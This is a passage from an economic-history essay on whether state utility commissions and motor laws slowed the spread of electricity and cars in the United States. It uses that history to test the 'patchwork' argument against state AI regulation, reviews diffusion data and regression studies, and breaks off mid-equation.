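# Did State Regulation Slow Electrification and the Early Automobile in the United States?

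## The patchwork argument, and who regulated electricity and cars

Between the 1880s and the middle of the twentieth century, electric power and cars went from curiosities to ordinary parts of American life. Cities, and then states, wrote most of the rules for both, and Congress got involved only later. City councils decided which companies could string wires along their streets, and state commissions later took over setting electricity prices. State legislatures decided how fast a car could go and whether its owner had to register it.

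Economists and historians have argued for decades over whether those rules helped or hindered. The question now bears on whether American states should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of state AI laws argue that many sets of state rules slow new technologies. Electricity and the car are two large cases in which Americans lived under such rules.

### The case against fifty rulebooks

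In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal AI standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A patchwork here means a set of differing state or city rules on the same subject that one firm or traveller must follow all at once. One reason he gave a month later, in the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was that state-by-state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

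The patchwork argument is that state laws differ in their definitions, duties and enforcement standards, so a company that sells nationwide has to pay people to keep up with all of them. Jones (2026) made this case for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, and also cited legal uncertainty. Matt Schruers, who runs the association, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that the burden could fall hardest on small businesses and lead some services to leave some states, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The argument concludes that innovation slows because money spent on lawyers does not go into the product.

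Differing state rules can burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose that following one state's rules costs a company a fixed sum F each year, whatever its size. A company that sells in n states with different rules pays nF, or nF/R as a share of its revenue R. If F is $100,000 and n is 50, it pays $5 million a year, which is half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. The dollar figures are invented, but the same pattern holds for any cost that does not grow with sales.

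The patchwork argument is weaker if a company can satisfy every state by meeting the strictest state's rule, because n in the formula then shrinks towards one. J.B. Branch, a defender of state laws writing in Gulf Today, says that large technology firms do this, and that many did it with California's privacy law. Opponents of state laws often agree that this happens but dislike the result. Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that California and New York "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". His complaint is serious, but it is in tension with the complaint about fifty rulebooks, because a company that follows California's rules everywhere does not pay to comply fifty times. The patchwork argument is strongest where rules conflict, as in Schruers's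 example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it.

Most opponents want preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower one's, federal over state or state over city. Congress can preempt state laws narrowly or broadly. Its 1978 airline law barred states from regulating rates, routes and services but, according to the Institute for Law & AI, left the vast majority of state laws on airplanes in place. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have preempted them broadly. Thierer's proposal would expressly bar state rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

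Opponents can also challenge state laws in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate trade, the Constitution limits state laws that burden that trade even where Congress has not acted. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law scholar Kevin Frazier gives the example of an Arizona law that penalised railroads for running trains of more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Arizona defended the cap as a safety measure, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), reasoning that train length needed a single national rule or none.

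Critics reject the premise. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, think the complaint "rings hollow", since AI companies already comply with heavier rules in the European Union. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, prefers many legislatures working in parallel to one working alone, because they come up with ideas independently. Branch adds that no serious evidence shows state rules hurting innovation, and points to booming AI investment. The boom is weak evidence, because investment can grow quickly and still be lower than it would have been without the rules, and share prices don't show the difference.

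### Who actually cites electricity and cars

Opponents of state AI laws often use the word "patchwork" but seldom mention electrification or the car. Steidler, a senior fellow at the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, made the comparison most plainly in *Congress must embrace sensible federal guidelines*, a 2026 opinion piece. He wrote that if a bunch of states had regulated the production of steel, electricity and the automobile, those technologies would have taken "many more years to come to fruition", and Americans might still be riding horses over wooden bridges with lanterns. Perry Metzger made a narrower claim in the Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*. He argued that broad state regulation in the months after Edison's first practical light bulb could have stopped electrification "dead in its tracks".

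State commissions oversaw the prices and territories of electric companies during the decades when most American homes were first wired, so Steidler is wrong to assume that states stayed out of electricity. His claim about "production" is easier to defend for cars, because states regulated drivers, roads and equipment such as lamps and brakes far more than they regulated factories. Metzger's claim concerns the months after Edison's bulb of 1879, when no state regulated electric companies, so the later record can neither confirm nor refute it.

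The more developed arguments for preemption rely on historical examples other than electricity and the early automobile. Thierer points to aviation, railroads, food and drugs, and above all the internet, which he says flourished because Congress spared it "50 State Computer Bureaus". The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* also uses the internet, along with the personal computer. Frazier's *Preempting Fragmentation*, published in the National Law Review in 2025, goes back to the 1780s, when the states worked against one another's trade policies under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* discusses self-driving cars rather than early automobiles.

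Defenders of state laws cite the older cases more readily. Sanders and Schneier list automobiles first among the industries that have coped with local regulation. In *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, an article in The Daily Signal, Hodges (2025) asked readers to imagine the federal government abolishing state driving laws overnight, and wrote that the utility commissions and safety codes of the electrical age "enabled a lifetime of innovation". Neither piece offers evidence on whether cars or electricity spread faster or slower because of regulation, and an industry can cope with rules that slow its growth.

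Frazier and Thierer would rather avoid industrial comparisons altogether, arguing in an article on the R Street Institute's site that people who reason from agrarian or industrial technologies "often get things wrong". They write that one state can regulate how a factory assembles a car without changing how factories in another state assemble the same car. AI is different, they argue, because a developer trains one model for everybody, and even the richest laboratory cannot afford to train to two standards, let alone fifty.

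The contrast is less sharp than they make it. Car makers also depend on long runs of one design, and they have gone to Congress for relief from state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) give the example of exhaust limits in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* California issued the first limits in the early 1960s. The industry opposed them, then argued that California was a special case. Manufacturers asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. Congress authorised federal emissions rules in 1965. The industry had found that it could accept two standards but not more, and in 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules, with a waiver for California alone.

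Most opponents, then, never state the historical claim, and it is fairest to treat it as an assumption their argument needs. They argue that differing rules raise costs and that higher costs slow innovation, and nothing in that reasoning is specific to AI. If it holds in general, there should be some trace of the effect in the spread of electricity and cars. If there is none, opponents have to rely on what is special about AI, as Frazier and Thierer do, and give up the general claim about new technologies.

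### Who regulated what, and when

| Date | Electricity | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s | City councils grant the first franchises | |
| 1887 | Massachusetts puts electric companies under a state board | |
| 1901 | | Connecticut sets speed limits; New York requires registration |
| 1907–1922 | Nearly thirty states create utility commissions, with the rush between 1907 and 1915 | States add licensing and equipment laws |
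| 1916 | | Congress begins regular grants for state road building |
| 1935 | Congress regulates holding companies and interstate wholesale power | |
| 1966 | | Congress orders national safety standards for new vehicles |

Electric companies needed the streets for their wires, so cities were the first to regulate them. A municipal franchise was a contract that let a company use a city's streets to sell electricity, usually for a fixed term and on set conditions. State law limited the cities' power. Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, a history of Chicago's gas companies, notes that courts in Connecticut, Kansas and Kentucky stopped local governments from using perpetual and exclusive franchises to shut out rivals. In Indiana, Illinois and Massachusetts, cities could not directly regulate a utility's rates.

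A state utility commission sets electricity rates, approves service territories and oversees utilities. Outside the railroads, only Massachusetts had such regulation in the nineteenth century, and Troesken describes even its powers as limited. The commissions that followed generally used rate-of-return regulation, which means setting prices so that a utility recovers its costs and earns an allowed profit on its investment. The utility may collect C + rB a year, where C is its yearly costs, B is the value of its investment and r is the allowed rate of return. A utility with $2 million in yearly costs, $10 million invested and an allowed return of 8 percent may collect $2.8 million a year.

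A state commission had no authority outside its state, but by the 1920s much of the electric industry's ownership crossed state lines. Holding companies owned controlling shares in operating utilities, often in several states. A state could regulate a local utility but might have no authority over its out-of-state parent. Congress passed legislation to address this in 1935.

Cars raised the border problem sooner than electricity did, because people drove them across state lines. A motorist could need a second registration to drive in another state unless the two states had reciprocity, meaning that one state accepted the other's vehicle registrations or driver's licences. Federal road money after 1916 did not displace state traffic law, and for another half century Congress left the design of ordinary cars largely to manufacturers and the states.

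Electricity and cars test different halves of the patchwork argument. Electricity mostly tests whether state regulation as such holds a technology back. An early power station served one town or district, and one council, later one commission, regulated it. Apart from holding companies, few electric companies had to obey many states at once. The car comes much closer to testing the effect of differing rules, because one owner might drive through four states in a weekend.

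### How a state rule could slow a technology, or speed it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, measured by the share of homes, farms, factories or people using it. Compliance cost, the mechanism cited in the AI debate, slows diffusion by raising prices or keeping small sellers out of the market. Uncertainty acts earlier, because a company that does not know what next year's legislature will require may put off building. The Reason Foundation adds that a rule based on a wrong guess about a young technology can make it develop in a worse way, and that nobody learns what benefits they missed.

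Rules can also bar entry outright. According to Troesken, a new gas company entered the Chicago market about once every two years between 1878 and 1897. In 1897 the Illinois legislature, partly in response to lobbying by the gas producers, passed the Gas Acts, which restricted entry and made mergers easier. No new company entered in the next 27 years. This is close to a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. Frazier fears something similar for AI. He argues that once a state requires audits, the auditors and the established laboratories that benefit from higher barriers to entry will both fight to keep the law.

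Regulation could also encourage adoption. A generating plant is expensive and cannot be moved, so investors have to worry that the city will force rates below cost once the plant is built. Customers, in turn, worry that the company will raise prices after they have paid for wiring and lamps. In Troesken's theory, a commission answerable to both groups could reassure them and make both more willing to invest. Safety rules might have a similar effect if people who fear fires from bad wiring or collisions with reckless drivers hold back until someone sets standards.

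A state rule may also end hostile local ones. In 1900 Chicago ordered its gas companies to cut their price from $1.00 per thousand cubic feet to 75 cents, and the companies avoided the cut only through litigation. Troesken finds the evidence consistent with the view that producers later sought state regulation as protection from the city. Similarly, one state motor law could replace dozens of town speed limits. In such cases state regulation reduces the patchwork, a possibility the AI debate rarely considers.

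### Slowed, compared with what?

Because these effects work in both directions, the claim that state rules slowed electricity or the car is meaningful only if it specifies what would have happened without those rules. Troesken cites the legal scholar George Priest's point that nobody can judge the effect of state regulation without knowing something about the institutions that came before it.

Chicago's gas prices show how much the choice matters. Gas is not electricity, but the city went through unregulated competition, unregulated monopoly, city rate-setting and state rate-setting within forty years. Competition and a cheaper manufacturing process cut the price of a thousand cubic feet from $2.38 in 1878 to $1.00 in 1897. The price stayed there under monopoly until the legislature let the city regulate rates, then fell to 85 cents in 1906 and 80 cents in 1911. The state commission took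 over in 1913, and the price was still 80 cents in 1914.

Whether the commission appears to have lowered prices depends on what its price is compared with. Its price was 20 cents below the unregulated monopoly's, but 12 cents above the 68 cents that the city's own 1911 ordinance would have reached by 1914 if the city had managed to enforce it. These figures are for one city in the dollars of the day, and they measure price, not diffusion.

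For electricity and cars, three comparisons matter:

- No rule. Companies and drivers answer only to ordinary contract, property and negligence law, and to their competitors. Steidler and Metzger seem to have this in mind.
- City rules. Councils go on writing franchises, rate ordinances and speed limits, each for its own streets. In 1907 this was often the realistic alternative to a state law.
- A federal rule. Congress sets one standard for the country, which is what Trump says he wants for AI.

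Advocates of preemption tend to shift between the first of these and the last. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, while the 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them. They also warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck itself, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration have. The federal comparison is the hardest to make for early electricity and cars, because Congress wrote no such rules in those years. The closest substitute is Britain, where Parliament legislated for both technologies almost from the start.

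## How fast electricity and cars spread

Americans wired their homes slowly at first. Thomas Edison's company opened the country's first commercial central power station in New York in September 1882, and after a month it had 59 customers, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. By the figures historians usually cite, about 8 percent of homes had electricity in 1907 and about 16 percent in 1912. For most of this period, no state except Massachusetts regulated electric companies.

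Electrification then sped up. Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study-guide page, puts the share of homes with electricity at 35 percent in 1920 and 68 percent in 1929. A study guide is a weak source, but its numbers fit the official record of electricity use. The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* shows home consumption rising from 910 million kilowatt-hours in 1912 to 9,773 million in 1929. Consumption grew faster than the share of homes with electricity, as one would expect if households that already had electric light went on to buy appliances. In the 1940 Census, the first to ask about lighting, 78.7 percent of occupied homes had electric lights.

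| Year | Homes with electricity | Electricity used in homes (million kWh) | Electricity used for all purposes (million kWh) | Registered cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | | | 6,029 | 23,000 |
| 1907 | about 8% | | 14,262 | 140,300 |
| 1912 | about 16% | 910 | 25,000 | 901,596 |
| 1920 | 35% | 3,190 | 57,125 | 8,131,522 |
| 1929 | 68% | 9,773 | 117,914 | 23,120,897 |

Factories switched to electricity sooner than homes did. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that steam engines provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929 electric motors provided about 78 percent, some 45 years after the first motor went into a factory. *Elektron* (Ausubel and Marchetti, 1997) puts the changeover at fifty years and calls the resistance to it "more mental than economic or technical".

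Devine's evidence is more favorable to the factory owners and suggests that those with large mills who waited in the 1890s had probably judged the costs correctly. A steam-powered factory ran its machines with belts connected to long rotating shafts under the ceiling, and the first electric motors just turned the same shafts. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power. Large plants still did better with steam, because big engines used fuel efficiently and the young electric companies could not supply much current at a good price.

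Factory figures are also a weaker test of state regulation than home figures, because many factories generated their own electricity and state commissions' rates did not apply to power a firm made for itself.

### Cars, and a worked growth rate

The car spread faster. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives 8,000 cars in 1900, 77,400 in 1905 and 2,332,426 in 1915. If N₀ is the number at the start, N the number at the end and t the number of years between them, the average yearly growth rate g is

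g = (N / N₀)^(1/t) − 1

Between 1905 and 1915 the number of registered cars multiplied by 30.1. It grew by an average of about 41 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years, and by at least 32 percent in every year of that decade.

Most states also passed their first motor laws in this decade. Most began registering vehicles between 1905 and 1915, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997).

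That overlap makes the data less reliable, because states that did not register cars had no count of them. The agency warns that it had to make many estimates to complete the series. If there were twice as many cars in 1905 as the table shows, growth over the decade falls from 41 to 31 percent a year, which is still very fast.

### Other countries

The United States was well ahead of the other large industrial economies in both technologies. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For much of the interwar period, an American worker used about three times as much as a European one. In the early 1920s the other countries were roughly where the United States had been in 1907. Their earlier study, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration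 in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), estimated that Britain, Germany and Japan lagged the United States by ten to fifteen years.

Ristuccia and Solomou's explanation is cheap fuel. British manufacturers paid about 1.65 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 1935, while American manufacturers paid 1.27 cents in 1929 and 1.02 cents in 1937. They attribute the difference to low American coal and oil prices. That is plausible, but they compare electricity prices, which also depend on the size of power stations, the cost of borrowing and the way governments set rates. Their comparison therefore does not rule out some effect of regulation in either direction.

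The gap was even wider for cars. Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2023), in *The Model T*, calculated each country's motor vehicles per head as a share of the American level. The 1927 people-per-vehicle figures come from Rieger's *The People's Car*, except those for Canada and Japan, which come from a newspaper item of the time, *27,650,257 Cars in Use*.

| Country | Vehicles per head, 1913 (US = 100) | Vehicles per head, 1929 (US = 100) | People per vehicle, 1927 |
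|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Canada | 48 | 54 | 11 |
| Britain | 36 | 14 | 44 |
| France | 19 | 14 | 44 |
| Germany | 8 | 4 | 196 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 1,398 |

Americans also led in telephones, but by less than in cars. In 1929 Germany had 30 percent as many telephones per head as the United States but only 4 percent as many vehicles. A general taste for new machines and higher incomes therefore do not fully explain the American lead in cars, since both should have raised telephone sales too.

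Comparing the United States with countries that had national laws cannot show that state laws helped electricity and cars spread faster. Britain, which regulated both technologies through Parliament, differed from the United States in many other ways, as did France and Germany.

Canada is a useful comparison because its provinces wrote their own motor laws, much as the American states did. The provinces generally had about half as many cars per head as the states across the border, and in 1919 Manitoba had fewer than half as many as North Dakota. Since both countries had a patchwork of laws, something else must have caused the gap. Eli and her colleagues attribute much of it to tariffs and to the cost of making cars outside Detroit.

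### Differences between the states

In 1921 General Electric, the equipment manufacturer, drew a map of the United States that sized each state by the number of its residents who had electricity. As RE Magazine, a publication for rural electric co-operatives, describes it, New York took up about a fifth of the country, Massachusetts and Illinois together took up another fifth, and the prairie states were slivers. Nationally, 57.3 percent of the population had electricity. Massachusetts, which had the oldest state board overseeing electric companies, led the states with 97.8 percent.

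These percentages are too high to be the share of people who had electric light at home. If the 35 percent of homes that were wired held 57 percent of the population, the average wired home would have had about two and a half times as many people as the average unwired one. General Electric probably counted everyone who lived in a place served by a power station, whether or not their own home was wired. If so, nearly everyone in Massachusetts lived in a place with electric service in 1921, and an unknown smaller share had electricity at home.

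After more than thirty years of state oversight, Massachusetts had wider access to electricity than any other state, which is some evidence against the view that oversight keeps electricity out. But Massachusetts was also small, rich and full of towns, and it would probably have ranked near the top without a regulatory board. The only place on the map with wider access was Washington, D.C., at 98.2 percent, which was entirely urban and under the authority of Congress.

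Car ownership varied just as widely. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Registrations, by States, 1900* (1997) lists 163,795 vehicles in California in 1915 and 11,634 in Alabama, although the 1910 Census had counted 2.4 million people in California and 2.1 million in Alabama. Connecticut, which had introduced speed limits in 1901, had 41,121 vehicles, while Arkansas had only 8,021 despite its larger population.

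The state with some of the earliest motor law had far more cars than a state that regulated late. This is not evidence that speed limits increased car sales, because legislatures tended to act once there were enough cars on the road to annoy people, which happened first where people could afford cars. Any comparison of early and late regulators has to account for this reverse causation.

Small changes in the state figures should also be treated with caution. Most of the early numbers are rounded to the nearest ten, which suggests they are estimates. Alabama's count rises from 4,370 cars in 1913 to 8,557 in 1914, just when the figures stop being round. Better counting probably explains part of that increase.

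### How much fast growth proves

State regulation did not stop cars or home electricity from spreading, so the strongest form of the patchwork argument is wrong. The number of cars grew thirtyfold in ten years while state after state began to regulate them. The share of homes with electricity rose from about one in twelve to two in three during the years when commissions took over from city councils.

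These growth figures do not refute the weaker claim that growth would have been faster without the rules. Suppose state motor laws cut the growth of registrations from 45 percent a year to the actual 41 percent. Without the laws, there would have been about 3.2 million cars in 1915 instead of 2.3 million, so the laws would have kept more than a quarter of the possible cars off the road. The official table would not show this loss, because it records only actual registrations.

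The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the harm. The actual number of cars passed 3.2 million during 1916, so a loss on that scale amounts to a delay of less than a year, far short of the "many more years" that Steidler had in mind. A delay of even five years for cars would mean that, without regulation, Americans would have owned more than eight million cars in 1915, the number they reached in 1920. It is hard to see who would have built them or who could have paid for them at 1915 prices.

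Comparing growth before and after regulation does not show whether regulation slowed adoption. Total electricity use grew by about 19 percent a year from 1902 to 1907, 12 percent from 1907 to 1912, and 11 percent from 1912 to 1920. Growth slowed as state commissions spread, but growth rates nearly always fall as a technology becomes common, because each further percentage point takes more new customers. Growth in car registrations also slowed, from 41 percent a year before 1915 to 28 percent a year over the next five years, and few people would blame that on laws that most states already had.

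### Causes other than regulation

Price is the best-documented alternative to regulation as an explanation for how fast cars spread. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 at between $825 and $850, and by 1920 it sold for less than $450, according to Rieger. By 1922 Model Ts made up 47 percent of all U.S. cars. Eli and her colleagues collected newspaper advertisements from 18 countries for 1914 and 13 for 1922, and found that the Model T cost roughly 20 to 130 percent more abroad. They also found that rural states began to pull ahead in car ownership between 1909 and 1913, just after the Model T arrived, which suggests that Ford found new buyers and did not merely take customers from other makers. Many states also passed their first registration laws in those years, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of the Model T. But the lower price explains the rush of farmers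 into the market much better than a registration law does.

Real income per head also grew, by 85 percent between 1890 and 1925 according to Rieger. Across the states in 1909, Eli and colleagues found an income elasticity of car ownership well above one, which is typical of a luxury. This means that a one percent difference in income went with a difference of well over one percent in car ownership. By 1919 the elasticity was well below one, as income mattered much less to who bought a car once cars were cheap.

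Population density helped the spread of electricity but hindered that of cars. A mile of electric line costs about the same whether it passes sixty houses or three, so companies wired towns first and farms much later. Ausubel and Marchetti put the midpoint of electrification at 1920 for town homes and 1943 for farms. Cars were most useful where neighbours and shops were far away, and by 1919 the more thinly settled states had more cars per head. A rural state could therefore be late with electricity and early with cars under the same legislature, which is one reason to distrust any single ranking of states as fast or slow adopters.

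Falling prices also helped electricity spread. Power Magazine, citing The Economist, reports that electricity prices fell an average of 6 percent a year in real terms between 1890 and 1920, or more than 80 percent in total. More than half of that period came before the 1907 rush to create commissions, so commissions could not have started the decline, though they may have affected it later.

Other obstacles had little to do with how states regulated utilities or drivers. Wiring a new house was fairly simple, but in an old one electricians had to run wires behind finished walls or along their surface. The owner had to pay for this work before having electric light, and a low rate approved by a commission would not have removed that cost. Landlords had little reason to bother if tenants were content with gas.

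Bad roads held back the car, particularly in spring and autumn, when dirt roads turned to mud. The Model T appealed to buyers partly because it sat high enough off the ground to get through. Roads were largely the responsibility of states, counties and towns, which could slow the car's spread by doing too little. Most arguments about the burden of state law leave out this kind of failure.

The Selden patent was also a legal obstacle, but a federal one that applied equally in every state. George Selden, a patent lawyer from Rochester, New York, obtained it in 1895 and claimed that it covered petrol-driven cars in general. From 1903 an association of manufacturers collected royalties under the patent and sued Ford, who refused to pay. Ford lost in 1909 but won on appeal in 1911. Registrations grew by at least 32 percent in every year of the dispute, so the patent did not stop the industry from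 growing quickly, though it may have raised prices and deterred some small manufacturers.

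## Statistical comparisons of states with and without electricity commissions

Comparing states tests the effects of regulation better than national growth figures do, because states created their commissions at different times. Around 1920, commissions regulated electric companies in most states, while only city councils regulated them in the rest. Since 1962, economists have used that difference to estimate how commissions affected prices, output and investment.

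Statistical comparisons of states with and without electricity commissions give conflicting results. A coding error spoiled the first estimate, and the states that created commissions early already had cheaper electricity beforehand. A 2012 study found that commissions greatly slowed the building of power stations. It is the best statistical evidence that state rules held electricity back, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

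### What it meant to have no commission

None of these studies compares regulated electric companies with unregulated ones, because a company in a state without a commission still needed a municipal franchise.

*Regime Change and Corruption* (Troesken 2006) lists 35 states that had commissions by 1920, though historians date some of the laws a year or two apart. The 13 states not on the list are Arkansas, Delaware, Florida, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Mexico, South Carolina, South Dakota and Texas. Most were farming states in the South or on the plains, so comparing them with New York and Massachusetts requires adjusting for many other differences.

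Some of the 13 had strict price regulation of their own. According to Troesken, ten states passed laws between 1900 and 1909 that let cities set gas and electric rates, and six of them (Arkansas, Florida, Iowa, Minnesota, Mississippi and Nebraska) are among the 13. Once a company's franchise ran out, the city could set the company's prices without its consent. In most other places the company had to agree to any change. Franchises typically ran for twenty to fifty years and included a price ceiling, but costs fell so fast that the ceiling soon had no effect.

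City regulation could also be corrupt. In St. Louis in 1898, the promoter of a railway company spent about $250,000 on bribes to win a franchise, and Troesken says much the same happened when the city granted lighting franchises. Because a council could later turn against them, companies generally refused to enter a city unless they could recover most of their investment quickly, so cities usually had to let them charge monopoly prices or close to it.

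The studies therefore estimate what happened when the power to make rules moved from cities to states. They cannot show how fast electricity would have spread without any rules.

### The first estimate, and its error

Before 1962 most economists took it for granted that commissions kept electricity much cheaper than a monopoly would have made it, and nobody had checked. Stigler and Friedland, in *What Can Regulators Regulate* (1962), checked with figures for the states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no commission. They used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who reviewed the study in Chicago Booth Review (1993), gives its form as

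price = f(D, S, regulation)

D stands for influences on demand (income and the share of people living in towns) and S for influences on cost (the price of fuel and the share of power from cheap hydroelectric plants). The last term marks whether a state had a commission.

Stigler and Friedland found that prices in states with and without commissions differed by less than 5 percent, and that output differed little too. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. They suggested that customers and investors could take their business elsewhere, which left commissions little room to change prices. The result surprised economists and prompted them to measure the effects of many other kinds of regulation.

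The figure was wrong because of two mistakes, both of which shrink the estimate. A yes-or-no variable is normally coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, but the data coded regulated states as 10. The calculation also used common (base 10) logarithms instead of natural logarithms, which translate easily into percentages. If commissions cut prices by a quarter, the natural logarithm of the price falls by 0.288, but the common logarithm falls by only 0.125. The coding spreads that fall over ten units, giving a coefficient of −0.0125, which would normally be read as a price cut of little more than 1 percent.

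Peltzman reran the main regressions on the original data, which Friedland gave him. With the coding corrected, the estimated effect of regulation was to lower prices by about a fourth and raise output by more than half. The evidence was no stronger, however, because multiplying a variable by ten divides both its coefficient and the margin of error by ten, so the ratio that determines statistical significance does not change.

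Stigler and Friedland compared the states at a single time, so their data fit equally well whether commissions made electricity cheap or states with cheap electricity were quick to create commissions. If commissions did cut prices by a quarter and raise output by half, they did a lot to spread electricity.

### Cheap states regulated first

Gregg Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978) compared states that adopted commissions between 1912 and 1917 with states that adopted them later. According to Geddes, in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (1992), Jarrell found that before regulation the early group had prices 45 percent lower, profits 30 percent lower and output per head 25 percent higher than the later group, even after he adjusted for differences in demand and cost. After regulation, the early group's average price rose 25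 percent and its average profit rose 40 percent.

Jarrell concluded that commissions served the utilities. Many cities had granted overlapping franchises so that companies would compete, and competition had kept prices and profits low. On this view the companies wanted a state commission because it would shield them from rivals.

Jarrell's figures can explain the corrected result of Stigler and Friedland even if commissions brought no benefit. If the price in late-adopting states is 100, the price in early-adopting states starts at 55 and rises 25 percent under commissions, to about 69. A comparison at that point would show electricity 31 percent cheaper in the states with commissions, even though the commissions had raised its price. The gap in Peltzman's corrected result was about 25 percent.

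Accounts of Jarrell's result differ. Geddes says prices rose after regulation, while Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract*, say they fell more slowly than in other states. Both could be right if the 25 percent is a rise relative to the other states at a time when prices were falling generally. The difference matters to households because electricity got more expensive in the first account, while in the second it got cheaper, but later than it might have.

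Jarrell's comparison also starts from prices that may have been too low to last. Troesken describes price wars between gas companies that ended in mergers and higher prices in Chicago, Atlanta, Baltimore, Buffalo, Cleveland and New York. In Chicago, rates rose 25 percent after the merger, with no state commission involved. If electric companies in the early-adopting states were in similar price wars, their prices would probably have risen anyway, and Jarrell would have wrongly attributed some of the increase to the commissions.

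### Capture or a safer contract

Since Jarrell, scholars have disputed the purpose of commissions. He described a case of regulatory capture. The rival explanation treats a commission as a safer contract than a city franchise, and resembles Troesken's theory that commissions reassured investors.

The second explanation depends on what economists call a quasi-rent. Suppose a utility needs $200,000 a year to run its plant and another $80,000 to pay the investors who financed it. If the city forces the utility's revenue down to $210,000, the company will keep running the plant, because closing it would leave the company with less. The $80,000 is a quasi-rent, which is money the company needs to justify building the plant but not to keep running it. A city council can take most of it through low rates or demands for bribes.

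Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, tested this idea by studying when states adopted commissions. He used a hazard model, which estimates the probability that a state adopts in a given year if it has not done so already:

h = Pr(adopts in year t, given no commission before year t)

States with more generating capacity per person, and therefore more utility investment that cities could take, adopted state regulation earlier. Neufeld found that this pattern was more consistent with regulation protecting existing investments than with it creating monopoly profits.

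Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, likes the theory but asks why protection had to come with a monopoly, since a state could have shielded several competing companies from city councils. He also asks what would stop the state from exploiting utilities itself. His first question is a good one because Wisconsin's 1907 law, which other states used as a model, let its commission control the entry of new companies. A law meant only to stop cities from cheating investors would not have needed that power.

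If commissions made loans to utilities safer, lenders should have charged less. *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2002) tested this with data on the bonds of individual utilities from 1910 to 1919. State regulation lowered borrowing costs, as the industry's leaders had hoped when they embraced it, but only slightly. Even a noticeable saving would have done little for customers. For example, a hypothetical utility with $10 million invested and $2.8 million in yearly revenue would need $50,000 less revenue a year if its investors accepted a return half a percentage point lower. That is under 2 percent of its customers' bills.

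Hausman and Neufeld also found that utilities in states with commissions produced more electricity than those in states without. That is evidence against capture, since a protected monopolist should sell less. But the states with commissions were different to begin with, which is also a problem for Stigler and Friedland's comparison.

### How early adoption biases the comparison

States that adopted commissions differed from those that did not, and these differences do not all affect the estimates in the same direction. Christopher Knittel's 2006 study, as Lyon and Wilson describe it, found earlier adoption in states with low prices, capacity shortages and few homes with electricity. Savitski (2001), in *Initial state regulation of investor-owned utilities*, found that more urban states were more likely to adopt and states with Republican governors were less likely.

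Simple comparisons make commissions look better in states where prices were already low before regulation, because people credit the commission with those prices. They also make commissions look better in more urban states, because companies wired towns first. A state with few electric homes has more left to wire, so electrification may grow quickly after the state adopts a commission, even if the commission did not cause the growth.

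The pattern Neufeld found biases the comparison the other way. A state that already has plenty of generators needs fewer new ones, so its investment will slow after it creates a commission even if the commission has no effect. An industrial state could have a lot of capacity per head and still too little for its factories, so Knittel's finding of shortages and Neufeld's of abundance could both be right.

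Estimating the effect of commissions therefore requires comparing each state with its own past and adjusting for how much capacity it had already built, as Lyon and Wilson did.

### Commissions and new power stations

Prices cannot settle the dispute, because both capture and the safer contract could raise them. A protected monopolist charges more to increase its profit, while a company whose rates cities have held down may need a higher price before it can invest. Lyon and Wilson therefore looked at generating capacity. A monopolist that raises its price sells less electricity and needs less capacity, whereas a company that no longer fears the city council should build more.

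They took figures for each state from the Census Bureau's reports on power stations, published every five years from 1902 to 1937. Their outcome, y, is the capacity that private utilities added between two censuses, divided by the capacity they had at the first of the two. If a state's utilities went from 10,000 to 22,000 kilowatts, y is 1.2, or growth of 120 percent. Written in one line, their equation is

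y_it = X_it β + D_it δ + η_i + υ_it

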